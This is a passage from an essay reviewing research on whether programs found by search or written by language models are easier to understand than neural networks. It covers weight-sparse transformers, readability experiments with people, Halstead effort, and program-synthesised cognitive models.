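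Size alone doesn't make code unreadable, because people already understand some very large symbolic models. The Unity game engine models moving objects, Pixar's RenderMan models light, and GLEAMviz models the spread of epidemics. These models may be too complex for any one person to understand completely, but teams can work on them one part at a time. They are weaker evidence about learned programs, because people divided them into parts while building them. Even in human-written software, a common kind of bug is a variable that no longer holds what its name describes.

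A comment on Wentworth's post argues that whether programs are easier to understand than neural networks depends on size. If a symbolic model needs five unlabelled parameters and a network needs 5,000, the symbolic model is clearly easier to understand, but if they need a trillion and a quadrillion, nobody will understand either model.

### Models too large to read

A program that modelled the whole world would have to include that tyres are usually black, what people wear to a wedding, and which inequality to try on a given maths problem. If it had a billion parts, each with an accurate label and explanation, reading all the explanations at one a minute, without a break, would take 1,900 years.

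A reader can check one decision a program has made without reading the whole program, just as they can follow one path through a huge decision tree. Predicting what the program will do in new situations is harder, because those situations may use branches the reader has never seen. A proof can cover all the branches, but only for a property that someone has thought of and can state precisely.

It may also be possible to find a smaller model. Cynthia Rudin, whose work Flint reviews, argued in 2019 that most black-box models could be replaced by interpretable ones that are about as accurate. Because a dataset is finite, there are usually many models that fit it almost as well as the best one, and one of them is likely to be simple. One model from her research uses three rules about age, sex and previous offences to predict whether someone will be arrested within two years. Finding the best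 short list of rules is a hard search problem, but once someone has written a good search algorithm, others can reuse it.

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to write Python programs that imitate how people and language models play repeated rounds of rock-paper-scissors. To compare the players, it examined the simplest programs that fit the data well rather than those that fit best. It measured simplicity with a formula based on the operators and operands in the code. The paper treats the programs as hypotheses, since a program can predict a player's moves without working the way the player does.

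Rudin's argument is most convincing for tables with a modest number of meaningful columns. For photographs, there may be many equally accurate models, none of them short enough to read. For images, she suggests an approach that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. A person can check those comparisons, but the early layers that detect the features are still an ordinary, opaque network.

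### Neural networks written as code

A general-purpose programming language can express a neural network. A few dozen lines of Python can load a billion weights from a file and multiply them by the input. This program is no easier to understand than any other neural network.

Restricting the language can stop the search from returning a neural network written as a program, but it can also exclude better programs. *DiPRL* notes that its language has no loops, so the search may return a readable policy that isn't the best one. Penalising program length can also help. At eight bits each, a billion weights add eight billion bits to the description length, so any shorter program that fits as well would score better than the network. If no such program exists, or the search can't find it, the search will still return the network.

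Conversely, a network can be written by hand like an ordinary program. Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, had language-model agents set the weights of small transformers directly, without training. When the agents used Claude Opus 5.5, their networks got every hidden test item right on 13 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and multiplication. One network finds greatest common divisors by the subtraction rule above, using a block of three neurons repeated 1,000 times.

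To test whether these networks were understandable, Mehta and colleagues had Opus 5.5 describe each one in at most 200 words. A fresh session of the model then rebuilt each network from its description alone. The rebuilt networks also solved all 13 algorithmic tasks perfectly. On average they had 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals, compared with 2,043 times for networks rebuilt without a description. The descriptions therefore conveyed how the originals worked, but only to another copy of the same language model, not to a person.

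These networks are easy to describe because the agents mostly used algorithms they already knew. How easy a model is to understand may therefore depend more on how it was made than on whether it consists of code or weights.

### Search versus design

Flint contrasts two ways of making things, design and search. In design, an engineer alternates between construction, which adds working pieces, and factorisation, which rearranges them into parts that are easy to describe. Search generates many candidates, scores them and keeps the best. Search does not favour factorised solutions, because a tangled solution scores as well as a tidy one.

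Design produces an artefact together with what Flint calls a helpful story, which is a simple and accurate account of the artefact. He calls an artefact comprehensible if it has such a story and is built from comprehensible parts with a limited amount of extra construction. A car is comprehensible because there is a simple account of how to drive it, another of what the engine does, and so on down to small components. A neural network that tells cats from dogs has a simple story as a whole (a picture goes in and a label comes out), but nobody can divide it into parts that have their own stories.

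Suppose a network sorts every test list correctly, and people will die if it ever makes a mistake. The tests only cover lists up to some length and numbers up to some size. Flint says he would examine the network piece by piece, write down what each piece seemed to do, and check whether the pieces together formed a correct sorting algorithm. He would be reconstructing an explanation of how the sorting works, which a programmer would have had from the start.

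An after-the-fact explanation of a neural network's answers may be inaccurate. Flint discusses a method that trains medical networks so that a decision tree can approximate their answers. On one task, the tree and the network agreed on about 85% to 90% of test cases. In the other cases, the tree doesn't help explain why the network gave a different answer.

By this definition, most program synthesis is search. The program x*x+2 is readable because it is short, but the synthesiser wasn't designed to make it readable. Library learning adds a kind of factorisation by moving shared code into subroutines. But it chooses the subroutines that save the most symbols, and Flint points out that short definitions aren't always easy to understand. Most people find linked database tables easier to grasp than a ring in abstract algebra, although the ring is simpler by abstract measures. He suggests measuring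 a description's length in concepts the particular reader already has. Library learning also doesn't supply a story in words, and the names and descriptions that LILO adds afterwards are sometimes wrong.

A language model that writes a program comes closer to designing it, because it can choose the parts, names and comments as it writes. But if a search loop keeps revising the program to raise its score, a comment may end up describing an earlier version. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the agent's explanations matching its edits. Rebuilding a model from its description is one way to check this, because a description that leaves out something important should produce a model that behaves differently.

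An experiment by Mehta and colleagues shows why an accurate explanation is useful. An agent wrote features to predict a person's brain activity from the words of a story. The correlation between predicted and measured activity rose slowly to 0.067, then jumped to 0.104, well above the 0.079 achieved by GPT-2 XL, an older language model. When the researchers read the new features, they found that these recorded only each word's position in the story. Position helped predict the measured activity because it was unusually high at the start of each scan and low at the end, whatever the story was about. The higher score alone would have looked like progress in understanding language.

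### Readable code from unreadable models

*Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code*, a forum post from 2023, proposes having language models write readable programs, so that people can check the programs instead of interpreting the models. People can trust a mathematical proof without trusting the mathematician because they can check the proof, but most people can't check a grandmaster's chess move that way. If a language model wrote a readable program that chose the moves, people could check the program and then trust its moves.

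The post's main example is medical advice. Developers can't test a language model on every input, so however carefully they train it, they can't be certain that it will never recommend homeopathy. If the model instead wrote a system of explicit rules, they might be able to prove that no input leads to that recommendation.

For many jobs, such as running a company, there may be no readable program. According to the post, nobody could then fully interpret a neural network that does the job either, because a complete interpretation would amount to such a program. So writing a new, readable program is no harder than fully explaining an existing network. But the argument doesn't cover partial interpretation. A method that only detected whether a network was lying would be valuable, even though it wouldn't produce a program that could run a company.

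Even if a readable program exists, writing it may be much harder than doing the task. People can recognise a face, for example, without being able to write a program that does. The post's author answers that labour was the main obstacle in the past. IBM's quiz-playing system Watson took a large team four years to build, but many copies of a language model could do centuries of programming work in a weekend. He concedes that people would have to make sure the model hadn't hidden a backdoor in the code.

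There may be no readable program that plays chess as well as the best neural networks. A strong player may have to favour positions with some odd-looking feature simply because they tend to win, with no deeper explanation.

One response is to make only part of the program readable. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, combines a hand-written search through possible moves with a small neural network that evaluates positions. A language model could write a thousand short functions that detect features such as a pair of bishops or three pawns in front of the king. If the network received the outputs of these functions, it might not need to be as large, which would leave less to interpret.

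Another response is that a rule can be understandable without a deeper justification. "When solving a maze, try starting from the end" is useful advice even if the person giving it can't say why it works. A program made of a thousand such rules would be decomposable in Lipton's sense, although nobody could run it in their head.

*Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) describes another mixed system. A language model writes readable rules for choosing which of several learned skills an agent uses. A reader can see from the rules why the agent switched to a skill, but not what happens within the skill.

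Language models can now write readable programs that do well on some control tasks. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra the source code of games and simulators and had it write policies for them. On 15 of 16 tasks, these policies beat networks trained by standard trial-and-error methods. In a StarCraft battle, one rule makes a ranged unit retreat when the nearest enemy melee unit comes within 2.8 map units, or 5.7 shortly after an attack. A reader can see that raising 2.8 to 4 would make the unit retreat while the enemy is farther away.

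The programs did worse when they had to work from recordings and the task required precise movement. On simulated running and walking, they averaged 59.9 points, compared with 80.6 for the best trained network. On tasks with a robotic hand, they averaged 17.4, compared with 34.8. Some of the programs also weren't very readable. One policy for a running robot uses a standard statistical method to predict each action from 10,000 recorded steps. Its code is short, but most of the robot's behaviour depends on fitted numbers.

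A critic of the 2023 proposal guessed that rule-based systems would fail on language tasks such as judging whether a text is positive or negative, or paraphrasing it. Mehta and colleagues' hand-written networks provide a partial test. Their best classifier of positive and negative sentences uses 1,515 word patterns and a rule that reverses positive words after a negation. It did far better than always giving the most common answer, but their networks did worse than that baseline at recognising paraphrases.

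### The price of interpretability

Instead of looking for a readable program, researchers can train a model to be more interpretable, for example by minimising

error + λ · complexity

The constant λ determines how much simplicity matters. Suppose complexity is the number of symbols in a formula, and the choice is between the four formulas fitted earlier to the noisy measurements 3.1, 5.8 and 11.2:

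| Formula | Symbols | Squared error | Total, λ = 0.01 | Total, λ = 1 | Total, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 86.09 | 86.10 | 87.09 | 96.09 |
| x*x | 3 | 12.49 | 12.52 | 15.49 | 42.49 |
| x*x+2 | 5 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 5.09 | 50.09 |
| 1.35*x*(x-1)+3.1 | 9 | 0 | 0.09 | 9.00 | 90.00 |

With λ = 0.01, the penalty is too weak, and the search still selects the formula that fits the noise. Setting λ = 10 makes the penalty so strong that the search selects x*x, which is inaccurate. Any value between about 0.02 and 6 selects x*x+2. The useful range is this wide because a short formula fits the data almost perfectly. If every accurate model is complicated, there may be no value of λ that gives a model both accurate and easy to understand.

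Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, measured this trade-off in small language models trained on Python code. During training, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They chose 20 simple tasks, such as closing a piece of text with the right kind of quotation mark, and removed everything a model didn't need for each task. The remaining circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The circuit for quotation marks had nine connections.

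Another circuit detected nested lists by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistakes. Understanding a network can therefore expose its weaknesses, much as reading clear code does. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) adds that many of the remaining weights can be explained one by one, which isn't true of ordinary networks.

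For a model of a given total size, however, setting more weights to zero made it easier to interpret but less capable. Making the model larger improved this trade-off. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, it is still hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Training them also takes much more computation than training ordinary models. Gao and colleagues think such models will probably never match the most capable ones.

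A restriction doesn't have to make a model less capable if it matches the structure of the problem. Allowing only sums and products makes it easier to find x²+2, and the result is readable and accurate on new inputs. But in the ARC-AGI-3 game described earlier, separate rules for each type of object didn't suit the game and made predictions worse. For photographs or ordinary language, nobody knows which restrictions would fit, and a wrong guess may produce only a weak or tangled model, with little indication of what to try next.

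## What readability tests have measured

Researchers can test whether people understand a program by asking them to predict its output, find a planted fault, or repair it. A correct prediction shows that a reader can carry out the steps, but not that they know what the program is for. To find a fault, a reader also has to compare what the code does with what it should do. Repair is closest to real work, but it also depends on how well someone writes code. These tests take time and need volunteers who can program, so many researchers instead rely on a language model's explanation of the program or a formula that counts its symbols.

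### Predicting a model's output

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model was always a linear regression, which adds a fixed amount for each bathroom, each square foot and so on. It used either two features or eight. Some participants saw the amounts it added as well as its predictions, and others saw only its predictions. The predictions were almost always the same across versions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the model was presented.

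In the first experiment, 1,250 participants guessed what a model would predict for 12 new apartments, then saw the prediction and gave their own estimate. Those who saw the two-feature model's numbers guessed best, while those who saw the eight-feature model's numbers guessed worst, even compared with people who saw no numbers.

Being able to predict the model didn't help people use it. People given the simple, visible model followed its predictions no more closely than people given the complex, hidden one. On ordinary apartments, they would have done better to copy the predictions exactly. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. Because the model added $350,000 per bathroom, its prediction was much too high, and people who could see this number corrected the error less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, gave the same result.

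The likely reason is that the numbers distracted people from the apartment. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimates before seeing the model, and those who saw its numbers corrected its errors better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a note pointing out the unusual apartments almost removed the difference between people who saw the numbers and people who didn't. These experiments compared two views of one simple model, not a program with a neural network, but they are good evidence that people can pass one test of understanding and fail another.

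Some researchers measure how long people take to work out a model's prediction. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (2018), people did this by hand for decision trees and were about two seconds faster on the last quiz than on the first. Practice alone can therefore make whichever model is tested second look easier.

Zi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, tested 32 students who had taken one programming course. The test used Python functions written by Code Llama, an early language model for code. The students first predicted from a description what each function should return for three inputs, then read the code and predicted what it would actually return. They got all three predictions right in 59% of tasks when using the description, but in only 32.5% when using the code.

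Half of the functions contained errors. When the code did something different from its description, 29 of the 32 students gave the same answer for both at least once. A weakness of prediction tests is that if the code is correct, a reader can answer from the description without understanding the code. Zi and colleagues included no human-written functions, so their results don't show that code by language models is harder to read than code by people.

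### Finding planted faults

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, had 35 students, academics and professional developers write one short piece of Java by themselves and another with a language model's help. The researchers then planted four faults in each piece and five in a third program that the participant had never seen. The times below are adjusted for differences in task and experience:

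| Code | Faults found | Seconds per fault found | Share of markings that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-written | 88.5% | 32.5 | 2.4% |
| Written with a language model | 80.0% | 41.6 | 3.4% |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 | 12.7% |

Part of this is memory. Participants said they had found 59% of the faults in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34% in the code they had written with the model. The experiment also can't show whether people write clearer code than language models do, because a language model had written two of the three unseen programs. One participant said that human-written code is easier to understand and gave the unseen program as an example, but a language model had written it.

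The model saved participants about ten minutes of programming on average, but they then spent 30 seconds longer looking for faults. That is a net gain for such small tasks. Some participants expected the gap in understanding to grow with larger programs. Those who relied heavily on the model and engaged little with the task understood their code significantly less. Oertel and colleagues also describe a study by Balepur and others in which 54 students built websites. Students who used a coding agent scored substantially lower on questions about their own code than those who used a chatbot.

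A synthesised program is unfamiliar to everyone who reads it. If the results carry over to synthesised programs, readers will take more than twice as long to find each fault as they would in their own code, even when the program is short and clearly written.

### Showing people the search

People may also want to know why a synthesiser returned a particular program, or why it returned none. *Interpretable Program Synthesis* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a synthesiser for regular expressions (patterns that match text) that showed users which programs it had tried. Users could browse samples or a tree of unfinished programs, and tell it which branches to explore or avoid.

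Zhang and colleagues had 18 students each do one task with a synthesiser that showed its search and another with an ordinary one, with 20 minutes for each. The students succeeded in 11 of 18 attempts when they could see the search and in 5 of 18 when they couldn't, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.09). On the two hard tasks, which the synthesiser couldn't solve by itself in 100 minutes, they succeeded in 5 of 12 attempts when they could see the search and in none of 12 when they couldn't (p = 0.04). Zhang and colleagues singled out these tasks after finding no significant difference overall, so the evidence is promising but weak. The study also measured how well people can steer a search, not how well they understand the finished program.

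### Explaining a program and rebuilding it

*Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, 2023) proposed a test much like the one Mehta and colleagues later used on their hand-written networks. One language model explains a program in ordinary words, without technical terms or line-by-line instructions, and a second checks the explanation for programming jargon. A third model, given only the explanation and a description of the programming language, tries to rebuild the program. The score is how closely the rebuilt program's behaviour matches the original's, using the best of five attempts.

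They first used GPT-4 to test ten ordinary C programs, such as one that lists prime numbers, and ten programs for the same tasks from a contest for deliberately obscure code. It rebuilt all the ordinary programs and none of the obscure ones. This is an easy distinction to make, so Bashir and colleagues also tested policies for MicroRTS, a strategy game in which players gather resources and build armies. They added useless lines that didn't change how the policies played, 10 or 23 to those that a search had found and 38 or 71 to those that people had written:

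| Policies and measure | Original | Fewer useless lines | More useless lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 found by search: same action | 94.5% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| 20 found by search: same match result | 84.0% | 70.5% | 49.0% |
| 10 written by people: same action | 98% | 92% | 85% |
| 10 written by people: same match result | 95% | 84% | 80% |

The percentages look high partly because most policies play alike. A policy picked at random from the same 20 chose the same action as the original 73.3% of the time. With 23 useless lines, GPT-4's rebuilt policies matched the originals no more often than a random one did. Bloat probably makes evolved programs harder to explain in the same way. The human-written policies scored higher, but they were in Java, which GPT-4 handled well, while the others were in a small language made for the game.

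The score depends on the language model as well as the program. A newer model might rebuild the obscure C programs, but that wouldn't make them easier for people to read. A high score also doesn't require understanding how the program works. A model could write its own program with the same output from the explanation "it prints the first 100 prime numbers". Bashir and colleagues still consider studies with people the gold standard. They also warn against using the score as a goal for the search, because the system might learn to produce explanations that break the rules.

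### Short code and readable code

Formulas are cheaper still. Halstead effort, a measure from software engineering, estimates how much mental work a program demands by counting its operators (such as + and ==) and operands (variables and constants):

effort = (distinct operators / 2) · (operands / distinct operands) · symbols · log₂(distinct symbols)

The expression x*x+2 has two distinct operators, each used once, and three operands, of which two are distinct. That makes five symbols, of which four are distinct, so the effort is (2/2)·(3/2)·5·log₂4 = 15.

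The formula can be badly wrong about which of two programs is easier to read. Here is the compressed leap-year test again, followed by a version that states the rule as people learn it:

```
y % (4 if y % 25 else 16) == 0

y % 4 == 0 and (y % 100 != 0 or y % 400 == 0)
```

If brackets don't count and if-else counts as one operator, the effort is 54 for the compressed version and 254 for the familiar one. The formula rates the familiar rule as almost five times as hard because it doesn't account for what readers already know. Replacing every variable name with random letters wouldn't change the score either. According to Bashir and colleagues, a 2021 study found that no existing measure of code understandability worked well.

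The gap can be wider in a whole program. Suppose the rule of an ARC-style puzzle is that coloured cells fall to the bottom of their columns, with 0 standing for an empty cell. A code golfer could write it in 54 characters:

```
lambda g:[*zip(*[sorted(c,key=bool)for c in zip(*g)])]
```

A clear version is several times as long:

```
def swap_rows_and_columns(grid):
    return [list(line) for line in zip(*grid)]

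def drop_coloured_cells(grid):
    new_columns = []
    for column in swap_rows_and_columns(grid):
        empty = [cell for cell in column if cell == 0]
        coloured = [cell for cell in column if cell != 0]
        new_columns.append(empty + coloured)
    return swap_rows_and_columns(new_columns)
```

The short version works because Python counts 0 as false, sorts false before true, and keeps equal items in their original order. A reader who doesn't know all three facts can't be sure the colours stay in the right order. But an experienced Python programmer might prefer something between the two versions. In a study by Zi and colleagues, 18 of 32 students said they had met Python features they didn't know, such as building a list in a single line, which both versions do.

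### Programs and networks fitted to the same choices

Psychologists have long written small programs by hand to explain how people and animals learn from rewards. *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (Castro, Tomasev and colleagues, 2025) adapted FunSearch to find such programs automatically. For each of three species, the programs it found predicted choices better than the best existing hand-made models.

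*AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues, 2026) compared programs with neural networks on five datasets in which people, rats, monkeys or fruit flies repeatedly chose between options and received rewards. For each dataset, AlphaEvolve searched for a Python program that predicted the next choice, and the researchers trained recurrent networks on the same task. On new subjects, the best programs were about as accurate as the networks. The programs did better on three datasets and worse on the human one.

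Nothing in this first search rewarded simplicity, and the programs were long and repetitive. They had comments and recognisable variable names, but their Halstead effort averaged 12.7 times that of the hand-made models. Like much of the machine code that STOKE finds, they were hard to read.

A second search then looked for simpler programs, each of which had to keep a set share of the first search's improvement over the hand-made model. Finally, a language model rewrote the results to make them easier to read, and an automatic test checked that their behaviour hadn't changed. The last column below gives the researchers' own judgement:

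| Share of improvement required | Halstead effort, compared with the best-fitting program | How well the researchers could understand the programs |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | Often not fully |
| 75% | 14% | Fully, with moderate effort |
| 50% | 9.8% | Readily |

The simplest programs had only about 59% of the hand-made models' Halstead effort, and nearly all the evolved programs still predicted choices significantly better than those models. So in these experiments some programs were as accurate as a network and others were easy to read, but none were both. The readable programs gave up little accuracy on most datasets, though, because the first search had improved on the hand-made models by only 0.5 to 1.4 percentage points on four of the five. On the human data, the improvement was 5.8 points.

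Reading the programs led Kasenberg and colleagues to new findings, though they needed tests to correct their first interpretation. On the human data, the programs appeared to adjust an option's value gradually after each reward, as in standard theories. When the researchers removed parts of the programs, they found that replacing the old value with the latest reward worked as well. The values of the other options drifted towards the average of recent rewards. Together, these rules predict that a high reward on the last turn makes people repeat their choice, while high rewards on earlier turns make them switch. The researchers checked the data and found this pattern, which standard models don't predict.

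In the monkey experiment, a new picture sometimes replaced one of the options. Earlier models treated the appeal of a new picture as a bonus added to its expected reward. Most of the evolved programs stored novelty and reward separately, which better explained how strongly the monkeys preferred new pictures at first. This suggests that different brain processes may be involved, which researchers could test with brain recordings.

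A readable program can still be the wrong explanation. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) notes that automated searches can find different programs that behave identically on the data, as `x+x+x` and `x*x+2` do on two examples. It suggests using brain recordings to choose between them. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) instead builds into the search checks that human modellers usually make themselves.

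Small networks may be readable too. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, found that networks with one to four units often predicted choices better than classical models did, and they consider such networks interpretable. A fair comparison would therefore test short programs against tiny networks as well as large ones.

None of these studies tested whether people understand programs better than neural networks. Kasenberg and colleagues compared how well programs and networks fit the data, but the only people who judged the programs' readability were the researchers themselves, who had designed the search. A direct test would give one group of people a program and another group a network with the same accuracy on the same data, then measure how well each group could predict its model's outputs, find the model's faults and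 change its behaviour.
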